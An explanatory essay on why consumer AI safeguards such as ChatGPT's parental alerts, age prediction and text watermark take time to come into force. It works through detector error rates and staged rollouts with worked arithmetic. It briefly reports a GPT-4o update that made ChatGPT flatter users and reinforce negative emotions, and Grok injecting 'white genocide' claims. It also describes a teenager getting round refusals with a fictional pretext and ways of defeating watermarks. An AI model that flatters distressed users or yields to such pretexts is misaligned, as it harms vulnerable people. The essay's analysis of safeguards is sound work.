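# The delay between building a safeguard and activating it in a consumer AI product

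## What it means for a safeguard to be in force

A safeguard in an AI product is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm. It may be part of the model, the surrounding software or the account settings, or it may be a procedure that company staff follow. Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have many safeguards, and companies often announce one well before it protects every user.

At 7:10 p.m. on 14 June, a mother links her account on a chatbot service to her fifteen-year-old son's. The service offers parental alerts, messages that warn a linked parent when a teenager's chats suggest a serious risk, and her settings page shows them as on. At 8:40 p.m., her son tells the chatbot that he wants to kill himself. The service takes a few hours to process a new link and cannot send alerts about his account until 10:30 p.m., so she receives no alert.

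The company had built and released the alert, and the mother had followed the instructions, but the alert was not yet in force. A safeguard is in force when it is on and working for a particular user, model and product at a particular moment. The wait of a few hours in this example resembles one in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of 1 December 2026, "it may take up to a few hours" after linking accounts before safety notifications can go out.

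### How a company switches a safeguard on

Some safeguards are behaviors the model learned in training, so they have no separate switch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the process. Staff take a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the company wants the model to direct suicidal users to a crisis line more reliably, it can train a new version, test it, try it on a small number of users and then replace the old version with it.

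The hidden instructions in a system prompt are much quicker to change than the model itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines a system prompt as text that the developer supplies and that by default accompanies every use of the system through the developer's own interface. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and reinforce their negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Quick edits can also do damage. The same paper describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 made it bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

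A classifier is a model that sorts text, images or accounts into categories, such as "possible self-harm" or "probably under 18". It runs alongside the chatbot. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and a router that sends the sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model from the one the user chose. A company turns a classifier on by running live messages through it. Engineers change it by retraining it or by moving its threshold, the score at which it raises a flag. With a lower threshold, it catches more real crises but also produces more false positives, which are harmless cases flagged by mistake. When OpenAI launched parental alerts, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it might sometimes "raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", but thought this better than staying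 silent.

An account setting can show that a safeguard is on when it is not in force. The company may also control the safeguard with a feature flag, a software setting that turns a feature on or off for chosen accounts without installing new code, and a parent can select "on" while the flag is still off. Safeguards also differ in their defaults. When a parent links a teenager's account on ChatGPT, the filter for sensitive content starts on, but quiet hours, which block the service at set times, start off. Other protections need no action from the family. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), the company automatically applied its teen protections wherever its system estimated that a user was under 18. A change to a setting may apply only to new conversations, as OpenAI notes on its help page, so a teenager who continues an earlier chat may still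 have the old settings.

Some safeguards are carried out by people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read flagged conversations in context, dismiss some, close accounts over others and pass the most serious on for further investigation, which can end in a report to the police. To put this safeguard in force, a company has to hire reviewers, train them and write down the criteria they apply, which can't be done by switching on a feature flag.

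A parental alert comes into force only when every part it depends on is ready. On ChatGPT, reviewers look at a serious self-harm concern before any notification goes to a parent, so the alert needs a detection system, a linked account, a reviewer and a working phone number or email address.

### From design to protection

The life of a safeguard has six stages that are worth keeping apart. The dates below continue the invented case.

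| Stage | What has happened | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Staff have written down what the alert should do and when | 10 January |
| Built | Engineers have finished the software, and it has passed internal tests | 20 March |
| Announced | The company has told the public about the alert | 2 April |
| Released | The first customers can use it | 1 June |
| Active on the account | The link between mother and son has taken effect | 14 June, 22:30 |
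| Working as intended | A serious message from the son produces an alert to the mother | 5 July |

The last gap needs an explanation. Suppose that a fault blocked alerts to parents who had given a phone number but no email address, that the mother was one of them, and that engineers repaired the fault on 5 July. For three weeks the alert was active on her son's account and could not reach her. Only on 5 July did it come into force for this family. (Auditors, who care about whether a control worked in practice over a period, call this operating effectiveness.)

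The total delay for an account is the sum of the intervals between successive stages. Write the six dates as t₁ to t₆, and the total is

(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄) + (t₆ − t₅) = t₆ − t₁.

In whole days, this comes to 69 + 13 + 60 + 13 + 21 = 176. The intermediate dates cancel out, so the total is the time from design to working protection. The separate intervals still matter because each has a different cause. For example, more engineers might shorten the 69 days but would not change a decision to hold the release until June.

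The stages can come in a different order. In September 2025, OpenAI was telling the public about an age prediction system that it was still building. When a company announces a safeguard before finishing it, the interval between "built" and "announced" is negative, and the intervals still add up to the total delay.

Most disagreements about how long a safeguard took are about which two dates to compare. In the invented case, the company can truthfully report that the link became active in three hours and twenty minutes, and a journalist can just as truthfully report 94 days, counting from the announcement to the repair. Activation delay is the time from a safeguard's release, or from the moment a user enables it, until it is in force on that user's account. For the mother, that is 34 days from the release or 21 days from the evening she linked the accounts. A neighbour who linked at the same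 minute and gave an email address would have waited three hours and twenty minutes. The delay therefore depends on the account as well as the safeguard, and a single figure for a whole product hides how long some families waited.

OpenAI released parental controls to all ChatGPT users on a single day, 29 September 2025, but they did nothing for a family until it had linked its accounts. A later addition reached users more gradually. On 30 October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the company said that it planned to notify parents when it paused a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, and that its new safeguards would begin rolling out in the next few weeks. On 1 December, 32 days later, OpenAI's help page still described these notifications as "gradually rolling out" and possibly not yet available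 for a given teenager's account. A parent could not have told from the article and the help page whether the notifications covered their own child.

In a staged release, a company switches a feature on for a growing share of users, countries or product versions instead of for everyone at once. The usual measure of progress is coverage, the share of relevant users or conversations for which a safeguard is in force. Coverage depends heavily on who counts as relevant. If a company has turned an alert on for 20 per cent of linked teenage accounts and it works on all of them, coverage is 20 per cent of linked accounts. If only 30 per cent of teenagers on the service have a linked account, the same alert covers 6 per cent of teenagers on the service.

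### Four situations that look alike afterwards

When a user comes to harm and no alert arrives, the safeguard may have failed, or it may not have been active yet. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes a dispute over this question. In October 2026 the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that parental alerts had hardly ever gone out in its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI answered that the testers had not waited for the linked accounts to become active. The testers replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period.

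Investigators of industrial accidents have long sorted such cases. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a technical standard, distinguishes flaws in existing controls from the absence of appropriate ones. *Barriers and root cause analysis* (2018), a practitioner's blog post, separates barriers that were in operation and failed, barriers that workers chose not to use, and barriers that did not exist. Neither scheme quite fits the mother's case on 14 June, because the alert existed and she had chosen to use it, but it was not yet operating. For consumer AI products, it makes sense to separate four situations.

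In the simplest case, no safeguard existed. Until July 2026, ChatGPT had no alert for parents whose teenager lost an account over violent activity. OpenAI extended its alerts to cover this on 13 July, according to an update note in *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*, the German edition of its parental controls announcement. The main evidence is the release log, the company's dated record of what it shipped. If the log has no entry for the safeguard by the day of the harm, and no finished version was waiting for release, the safeguard did not exist. A public promise or a design document does not change that, though a design document may show that the company had foreseen the danger.

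A safeguard can also exist without being in force, as on the evening of 14 June. Here the engineering records show that the safeguard was finished, and the account records show why it did not apply: a feature flag still off, an invitation the teenager had not accepted, a conversation older than the new setting. In the invented case, the mother linked the accounts at 19:10 and the son wrote his message at 20:40, but the system could not send an alert until 22:30. If he had written at 23:00, the same logs would point to the fault with phone numbers instead.

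If he writes a similar message on 20 July, when everything works, and still no alert arrives, the safeguard was in force and failed. The classifier may have scored the message too low, or a reviewer may have read it and seen no danger. The relevant records are the score and threshold on that day, the reviewer's decision and its time, and the delivery receipt for any message to the parent. A late alert can also count as a failure if there is a stated target. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. By that target, an alert that arrives five hours later has failed. A single missed alert does not prove that the safeguard was off, since OpenAI tells parents on its help page that notifications may not identify every concern.

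The remaining possibility is that the safeguard was in force and somebody got around it. The son might tell the chatbot that he is writing a novel and needs realistic detail. The evidence is mostly in the conversation, which should show a request, a refusal and a reworded request. Some cases are hard to classify. If he unlinks the accounts, which a ChatGPT teenager can do at any time, the parent receives a notice and alerts stop, so the alert is no longer in force. And if he uses a thin fictional excuse that a good classifier should have caught, that is arguably a failure of the safeguard. The full text of the exchange matters more than the label, because a company has some reason to prefer the word "evasion" and a bereaved family has some reason to resist it.

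Each situation needs a different remedy. A faster link, or a settings page that showed alerts as "not active yet", might have helped the mother on 14 June, but a better classifier would not have.

The company holds nearly all the evidence that would distinguish the four. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and system documentation and give investigators access on request. For a chatbot, investigators would also need the version of the model that answered, the system prompt at the time, and the history of the feature flag on the user's account.

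An outsider can still look for an activation delay by comparing accounts. The U.S. Department of Energy standard includes a method called change analysis, which compares an incident with earlier occasions when the same thing did not go wrong. To apply it to the alert, a tester would send identical messages from an account linked an hour ago and from one linked a week ago. If only the older account produced an alert, that would suggest an activation delay. If neither did, a short activation delay could not be the whole explanation, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the company had turned the feature on for either account.

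The standard also cautions that the method has limited value when subtle changes go unrecognised, and chatbots can change without much notice. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had not contained enough information about the changes. Anyone reconstructing a conversation from that weekend using only the public notes would have had trouble establishing which model and instructions had been in use.

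## Why a safeguard waits before release: accuracy, expert advice and privacy

A company that has built a detector for suicidal messages still has to choose its threshold. Engineers typically run the detector on chats that people have labelled, count the hits and mistakes at each setting, and pick a setting with a balance the company will accept. This choice can delay a release because dangerous chats are rare and even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

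### The arithmetic of false alarms

If 100 out of 1,000,000 chats show real danger, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them raises 90 true alarms and misses ten. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 chats, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and only about one flag in 112 is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent leaves about 100 false alarms. The last row of the table below assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.

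| | 1% error rate | 0.01% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 9,999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Reviewers' time | 841 hours | 16 hours |

At the first setting, 21 people would have to read flagged chats for a full working week to find 90 real cases, and they might well grow careless after dismissing a hundred harmless ones. If the company skipped the review and alerted parents directly, about 10,000 families would get a frightening false alert. Their teenagers would learn that a song lyric or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* can trigger a message to their parents. Even when no alert goes out, users lose some privacy because a stranger has read their chat. The second setting reduces all of these problems by a factor of about fifty or more, but the detector still misses the same ten dangerous chats.

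The table overstates the benefit of the second setting, though, because its figures are for a detector that still catches 90 of the 100 crises. Raising the threshold on the same detector removes real alarms along with false ones. If the stricter threshold caught only 60, families would receive about 9,900 fewer false alarms, but the company would miss 30 more crises. To reduce false alarms and still catch 90 crises, engineers need a better detector, which requires more labelled examples, training and testing, and so delays the release.

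Human review can let a company release a safeguard sooner. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms and pass on 95 per cent of the real ones. Parents then receive about 100 false alerts and 86 true ones, close to what the much better detector would have given them. Reviewers must spend 841 hours reading per million chats, however, and strangers still read what thousands of harmless users wrote. OpenAI chose human review for its parental alerts.

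### Parental controls, April to September 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods in the last months of his life, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). In August they sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging, among other things, that it had rushed testing its model. In early September the company promised parental controls within a month, though some press accounts say it first announced them in August.

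On 16 September, OpenAI repeated in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that the controls would arrive by the end of the month and listed what they would do. It released them on 29 September, about five months after the death and four weeks after the earlier promise.

It is hard to establish how much of this existed before the lawsuit, because OpenAI's September announcements give no start date for the work. At least one feature seems to have been added late. On 16 September OpenAI described blackout hours as "a new control we're adding", and 13 days later it released them under the name quiet hours. But the release also included account linking, a content filter, several optional settings and an alert system with trained reviewers. Doing all of that from nothing in about a month would be fast, so some of the parts were probably under way earlier, though no document confirms this.

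The explanation for the delay depends on how far along the safeguard was in the spring. If OpenAI had a nearly finished version by then, somebody decided to hold it or give it low priority. If design began in August, the Raine family's case belongs with those where no safeguard existed, and a faster release process would not have helped. Dated design documents and the code history would settle the matter, and the family's lawyers are better placed than the public to get them.

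Expert advice does not seem to have delayed the controls for long. OpenAI said it had worked with Common Sense Media and other advocacy groups, and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On the day of release, it was still working with mental health and teen experts on the design of the alerts, and it had not settled when to contact the police. The consultation continued after the release, and by October OpenAI could also draw on a council and a network of physicians with more than 250 specialists from 60 countries.

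Advisers like these can help set the threshold by considering what engineers can't measure, such as what a wrong alert does to a fifteen-year-old's trust in her parents, or how a violent father might react to one. Tests on labelled chats show only how often a detector is wrong.

### Age prediction

Age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025, while still building it, and began releasing it on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, 126 days later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The release in the European Union was to follow "in the coming weeks".

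The system has since grown. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, by late November 2026 it might also consider the general topics that a user talks about. It could overrule the date of birth given at sign-up, and it could change its mind: an account that had been in the adult version for months could move into ChatGPT for Teens after a new estimate. The page also set out terms for verifying one's age in Italy, which suggests that the system had by then reached at least part of the EU. (Outside testers have separately examined whether it moves the accounts it should.)

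When the system is unsure or has too little information, ChatGPT defaults to the teen version. This places teen restrictions on more adults so that fewer teenagers get an adult account. Soon after the release, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode. In March 2026, The Decoder cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would be misclassified. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* takes the same percentage from the same Journal report, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

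OpenAI's help page gives no error rates for adults mistaken for teenagers or teenagers mistaken for adults. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many adults the company has restricted for each teenager it has protected, or tell whether the system has improved since the Journal's report.

An adult the system has misjudged can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". But by late November, according to the help page, only adults whom a new prediction had moved out of the adult version could verify at any time. For others the option depended on the account,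 and a bug in the mobile apps was showing the verification button to people who could not use it.

The appeal also prompts many of the privacy complaints. The frustrated adults in TechRadar's report objected to handing over personal data to undo somebody else's mistake, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, described the arrangement as Persona's biometric age check in disguise. A user who does not want OpenAI to estimate her age can stop it by verifying with Persona, if her account offers the option, but that means accepting another kind of data collection. She can also object by email, or do nothing and keep using ChatGPT with teen restrictions.

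Before the release, Vaishnavi J (2025), who advises companies on youth safety, raised a broader objection in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. She argued that age prediction depends on watching behaviour, which comes close to surveillance, while collecting less data can make the predictions worse and leave younger teenagers undetected. She also noted that ChatGPT lacks the outer checks many services have, such as an app store's age gate or a credit card, so prediction becomes the first check rather than a backup. OpenAI says it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. Vaishnavi J thinks they conflict less often than the industry assumes, and suggests alternatives such as estimating age on the user's own device or using a cryptographic proof of age. She acknowledges that these methods also sacrifice some accuracy and convenience, but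 they weaken the claim that a company must either watch its users closely or leave children unprotected.

### The same classifier and adult content

OpenAI also needed age prediction to restrict erotic content to adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow such content. When critics asked how the company would keep children away from it, OpenAI pointed to the age prediction system it was building (Fortune, 2025). In December the company's head of applications, Fidji Simo, gave the first quarter of 2026 as the launch date for the erotic content. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described the January release of age prediction as part of the preparations for that launch.

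That same month, according to The Decoder's account of the Journal report, OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously objected to the plan. QOSHE's *OpenAI's delayed 'adult mode' underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026) reported that the company confirmed a second delay on 6 March. Later in March, The Decoder described the launch as postponed indefinitely, although OpenAI said it was still coming. The misclassified minors and the advisers' objections both came before the postponement, and either would have been a good reason for it, but neither report proves which one caused it.

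The same classifier error rate can justify releasing teen protections early and postponing adult content, because mistakes have different consequences in each case. If the classifier misses 12 per cent of teenagers when applying teen protections, those teenagers are no worse off than they would have been without it, and the other 88 per cent are better protected. If it makes the same mistake when unlocking erotic content, it gives those 12 per cent access to something that ChatGPT did not offer anyone before.

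### A watermark that stayed in the laboratory

OpenAI's text watermark is the best-documented safeguard that the company built and then withheld. A language model chooses each word from several likely candidates, and a random number often decides between near-equals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of choosing between "overcast" and "grey" to follow "The weather today was cold and". A watermark uses a secret key to steer many such choices, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector with the same key can find.

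In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated a tool for detecting AI-written text for roughly two years, and that the tool had been ready for about one. A person quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* said release was "just a matter of pressing a button". Futurism found the refusal to release it surprising, and pointed to its reported accuracy of 99.9 per cent and to uses such as catching students who cheat. Willison (2024) highlighted the Journal's report that, in a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT's own users were less keen. According to figures relayed by Digital Trends, 69 per cent of them expected such a tool to be unreliable and to cause false accusations of cheating, and 30 per cent said they would stop using the chatbot.

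OpenAI gave its reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between words and then deleting it. The watermark might also stigmatise people who write in English as a second language and use AI for help. The company was prioritising images and audio, which it thought riskier. It also noted that, as in the calculation above, a low false positive rate still yields many false positives when the tool checks a lot of text.

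OpenAI had already released a different sort of detector in January 2023, a classifier that estimated from the text alone whether a machine had written it. According to Digital Trends, it caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. At those rates, if a chatbot had written 100 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would have flagged 26 of them, along with 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. OpenAI withdrew it later that year.

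The watermark is now partly in use because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-detectable form, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced a text watermark called textGrain, planned for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in the EU over the following weeks. According to New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), published on 24 November, the mark was still to be off by default for customers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface. Only approved organisations may use the detector. Competitors went further, with Google marking text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024 and Anthropic marking text worldwide on supported models, as ASCII.jp's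 *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026) explains.

The detector's accuracy had not removed the old objections by then. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that, in OpenAI's tests, the detector wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of unmarked passages. It found the mark in about 80 per cent of passages of roughly 150 words and 95 per cent of passages twice as long. In a separate test on the longer passages, detection fell from 92 to 66 per cent when a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17 per cent when a quarter were replaced. These figures are for textGrain, and the 2024 tool may have behaved differently. Editing and false positives were problems in both years, but the legal duty had changed. Desmarais adds that the EU has set no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work.

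That 1 per cent matters less here than in the suicide example, because AI-written essays are far more common than chats showing real danger. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 long passages carry the mark. A detector that finds 95 per cent of them raises 950 true flags and 90 false ones, so more than nine flags in ten are right. If every cheat replaces a quarter of the words, the true flags fall to about 170 while the 90 false ones remain. The detector then misses most cheats, and about a third of the students flagged are innocent.

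### When an imperfect safeguard is better than none

The argument for waiting holds that a safeguard with many errors does harm of its own. To test it for the suicide detector, let L be the average harm that a true alarm prevents and c the average harm that a false alarm does. At the first setting, the detector does more good than harm if

90L > 9,999c, or L > 111c.

At the second, it does so if 90L > 100c, which means L > 1.1c. L is smaller than the value of a life because many true alarms reach parents who already know or who respond badly.

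Whether L exceeds 111c depends mostly on what the company does with a flag. If the chatbot only adds a crisis line's number to its answer, a mistake briefly irritates the user, and even the crude detector seems worth releasing at once. If an alert goes straight to parents, it is much less clear whether to release the detector, and if police visit the user's home, the crude detector probably does more harm than good. A company can therefore release one detector with several thresholds, a low one for the phone number and a higher one for the alert, without waiting for the accuracy that the most intrusive response requires.

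Each day of waiting also means more missed true alarms. Suppose the service handles a million such chats daily and the better detector will take another 100 days. If the company runs no detector in the meantime, it misses 9,000 true alarms and spares people 999,900 false ones, which is still 111 false alarms for every true one. A longer wait increases both totals but doesn't change which choice is better, so expecting a more accurate version next year is no reason to hold back one that already does more good than harm.

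This sum leaves out the lasting effects that early mistakes can have. A parent who has had three false alarms may ignore the fourth, and one who trusts the alerts completely may stop paying attention to her son, though the detector misses ten of every hundred dangerous chats. Teenagers who fear being reported may turn to a chatbot with no safeguards. But some improvements come only from use. OpenAI said that deploying age prediction was helping it learn which signals improve accuracy.

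By this test, the company had a good case for releasing parental alerts with human review, for using age prediction to apply teen protections if adults could easily appeal, and for holding back adult content. The watermark is harder to judge. Most of the harm that OpenAI feared in 2024, false accusations and stigma, comes from people using the detector, and the company could have marked the text while giving the detector only to a few researchers. It adopted roughly that arrangement in the EU two years later. If the survey was right, doing this in 2024 might have lost it users. But a watermark can't be added to text that people have already copied and published, so no future detector will find one in what ChatGPT wrote while the tool was unreleased.

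Restricting the detector also has a drawback. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that people accused because of a watermark may be unable to repeat the test or check the detector's accuracy.

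## How staged release leaves some users unprotected

Even after a company judges a safeguard good enough to release, it often doesn't switch the safeguard on for everyone at once. Software companies release many changes in stages, so that a mistake reaches few people before somebody notices it. The delay matters more for a safeguard than for an ordinary feature, because the users who get it last go without protection while they wait.

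### The steps of a staged release

Engineers releasing a parental alert would normally use a feature flag to turn it on first for the company's own staff. Staff quickly find crashes and broken buttons, but few of them write to a chatbot the way a distressed fifteen-year-old does. The company can also run the new classifier on live messages without acting on the results, which engineers call shadow mode. Parents receive no alerts, but staff learn how many the system would have sent and can read a sample of the chats behind them.

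The next group is a small random share of customers, perhaps 1 per cent. A common method is to scramble each account's ID and the flag's name into a number from 0 to 99. Accounts assigned 0 get the feature. To expand to 10 per cent, engineers add the accounts assigned 1 to 9. An account's assigned number never changes, so everyone who already has the feature keeps it.

Releasing a safeguard to a random share of accounts lets the company compare accounts with and without it over the same days. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, cautions that the group can't separate the effect of the teen settings from any change to the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI could have avoided that problem by comparing teenagers who had the new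 version with teenagers still waiting for it, provided it had chosen at random who got it first.

When a safeguard needs two accounts, random selection can protect a much smaller share of pairs than of accounts. Suppose an alert works only when the flag is on for both parent and teenager. If engineers turn it on for a random 10 per cent of accounts, the alert works for 1 per cent of linked pairs. At 50 per cent of accounts, it works for 25 per cent of pairs. Engineers can prevent this by selecting whole families instead of individual accounts.

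During each stage, staff monitor error messages, the number of flags, complaints and review times. They expand the release if these figures stay within limits, which they should write down beforehand. Some problems appear only as the release reaches more users. For example, a review team that copes easily at 1 per cent coverage faces about a hundred times as many flags at full release.

If something goes wrong, engineers can roll back the release by turning off its flag. For most features, this returns users to a version that worked, but rolling back a safeguard removes protection from people who had it, some of whom may not hear about the change. Turning off a flag also reverses only what the flag controls. To undo a change in the model itself, a company has to restore the earlier model, which took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o in April 2025. When only one part of a safeguard is faulty,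 it is usually better to turn off just that part. For example, an alert system with faulty text messages can keep sending emails.

### Countries, subscriptions and old apps

The flag is only one of several reasons an account may lack a feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated log of product changes, contain examples of each from August to October 2026, nearly all involving ordinary features. On 20 October, for instance, OpenAI began gradually releasing locked chats, which hide a conversation from the user's history. In a release like this, two people with the same phone, country and subscription can have different versions of ChatGPT on the same day.

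Availability can also depend on country. When OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A safeguard may arrive late in a country for reasons specific to the safeguard. A classifier that engineers tested mainly in English may do badly in Portuguese, crisis line numbers differ by country, and privacy law may restrict the data that the system uses. OpenAI's age prediction reached the European Union later than other markets.

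Companies also release features by subscription tier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in ChatGPT to paying customers on 7 October and to the Free and Go plans a day later. That order makes sense for an expensive new model, but it's a poor one for a teen safeguard if most teenagers use the free version. If 9 million of 10 million eligible accounts were free, a one-day delay would leave those 9 million unprotected for a day.

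An outdated app can keep some safeguards from reaching the user. A classifier or retrained model on the company's servers works regardless of the app's version, but changes to the app itself can require an update. For example, one August change to how ChatGPT displays images on Android required version 1.2026.216 or later. A warning that appears before a teenager uploads a photo may also need new code on the phone. If so, a teenager who has turned off automatic updates won't see it, even if the flag is on.

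Coverage shrinks when an account must meet several conditions to get a safeguard. Suppose the flag is on for half of all accounts, 90 per cent are in countries where the feature is available, and 80 per cent have a recent enough app. If the three conditions are unrelated, coverage is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36 per cent. Turning the flag on for everyone raises coverage to 72 per cent. An engineer could then truthfully call the release complete, though 28 per cent of accounts would still lack the safeguard.

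### Counting the unprotected days

The cost of a staged release depends on how many accounts wait and for how long. An account-day is one account for one day. If N accounts are eligible and stage i covers a share cᵢ of them for dᵢ days, the number of unprotected account-days is

U = N × Σ (1 − cᵢ)dᵢ.

A hypothetical service with 10 million eligible accounts turns on a safeguard for 1 per cent of them for three days, 10 per cent for the next four days and 50 per cent for the next seven, and then for everyone. This example assumes one serious event, such as a suicide attempt after a conversation with the chatbot, for every 10 million account-days, or one a day across the service.

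| Stage | Unprotected account-days | Events on unprotected accounts | Events on covered accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 3 days | 29.7 million | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 10% for 4 days | 36.0 million | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% for 7 days | 35.0 million | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total, 14 days | 100.7 million | 10.1 | 3.9 |

About ten serious events therefore occur on accounts that are still waiting for the safeguard. It wouldn't have prevented all of them, but if it prevents half of the events on the accounts it covers, the staged schedule results in about five more serious events than releasing a working safeguard to everyone on the first day.

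In the first stage, the engineers expect 0.03 serious events on covered accounts (last column), so they will almost certainly see none, whether the safeguard works or not. Even in the week at 50 per cent, they would expect about two events on covered accounts if it works and three or four if it does nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stages can reveal crashes, false alarms and overworked reviewers, but they can't show that the safeguard prevents the harm it was built to prevent.

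### When a faster schedule is justified

The argument for staged release is that it limits the harm from a faulty safeguard. Suppose a fault sends one false alert to a parent for every 10,000 account-days, and staff take three days to find and fix it. At full coverage, 3,000 families receive a false alert. At 1 per cent coverage, 30 do. But during those three days at 1 per cent coverage, three serious events also occur on unprotected accounts, and it isn't obvious that sparing 2,970 families a fright justifies leaving those accounts unprotected.

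The comparison changes if the fault is worse, for example if a safeguard meant to guide suicidal teenagers to help instead cuts off every conversation that mentions suicide, including those in which the old version would have given a crisis line's number. This example assumes that the working version halves the rate of serious events, that the faulty version triples it, and that staff discover the fault after three days and turn the safeguard off. The table gives the expected number of serious events among all 10 million accounts over the fourteen days. With no safeguard, there would be 14.

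| Schedule | If the safeguard works | If it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| 1% for 3 days, then everyone | 8.5 | 14.1 |
| The full 14-day schedule | 12.0 | 14.1 |

If the chance of such a fault is one in ten, releasing to everyone at once is best, with 8.3 expected events against 9.0 for the short trial and 12.2 for the full schedule. If the chance is one in three, the short trial is best, with 10.3 expected events against 11.3 for immediate release and 12.7 for the full schedule. Immediate release and the short trial have the same number of expected events when the chance is one in five.

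The full schedule never does better in this comparison because staff are assumed to find the fault in the first three days. That is plausible if the fault makes the chatbot end conversations abruptly, since anyone reading a sample of conversations would notice. It's much less plausible for a fault that affects only a few users, such as speakers of a less common language, or one that appears only when reviewers have too much work. The 10 per cent and 50 per cent stages justify the added delay only if they can catch faults like these. A company that keeps them can still shorten them. With one day at each stage, the unprotected account-days fall from about 101 million to 23.9 million, and the expected events on waiting accounts fall from ten to between two and three.

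A faster schedule is justified when people are being harmed now, the safeguard has done well in shadow mode, its mistakes do little harm, and staff can turn it off within minutes. A safeguard that adds a crisis line's number to answers about suicide probably meets all four conditions and could be released to everyone on the first day. An alert to parents should have a short trial first, and a referral to the police a longer one.

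A company could also give the safeguard first to the accounts it thinks are most at risk, instead of a random share. If half of all serious events occurred on a tenth of accounts, starting with that tenth would cover half of the events. But a faulty safeguard would then reach the most vulnerable users first, and the company would lose the fair comparison that a random share provides. This approach seems worthwhile only after shadow testing has shown that a serious fault is unlikely.

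### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version of ChatGPT with study tools and stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI wrote that users who state an age in that range, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, "are automatically placed" in this version. The announcement contained no release schedule, so a parent reading it that day could reasonably have concluded that her son already had the new protections.

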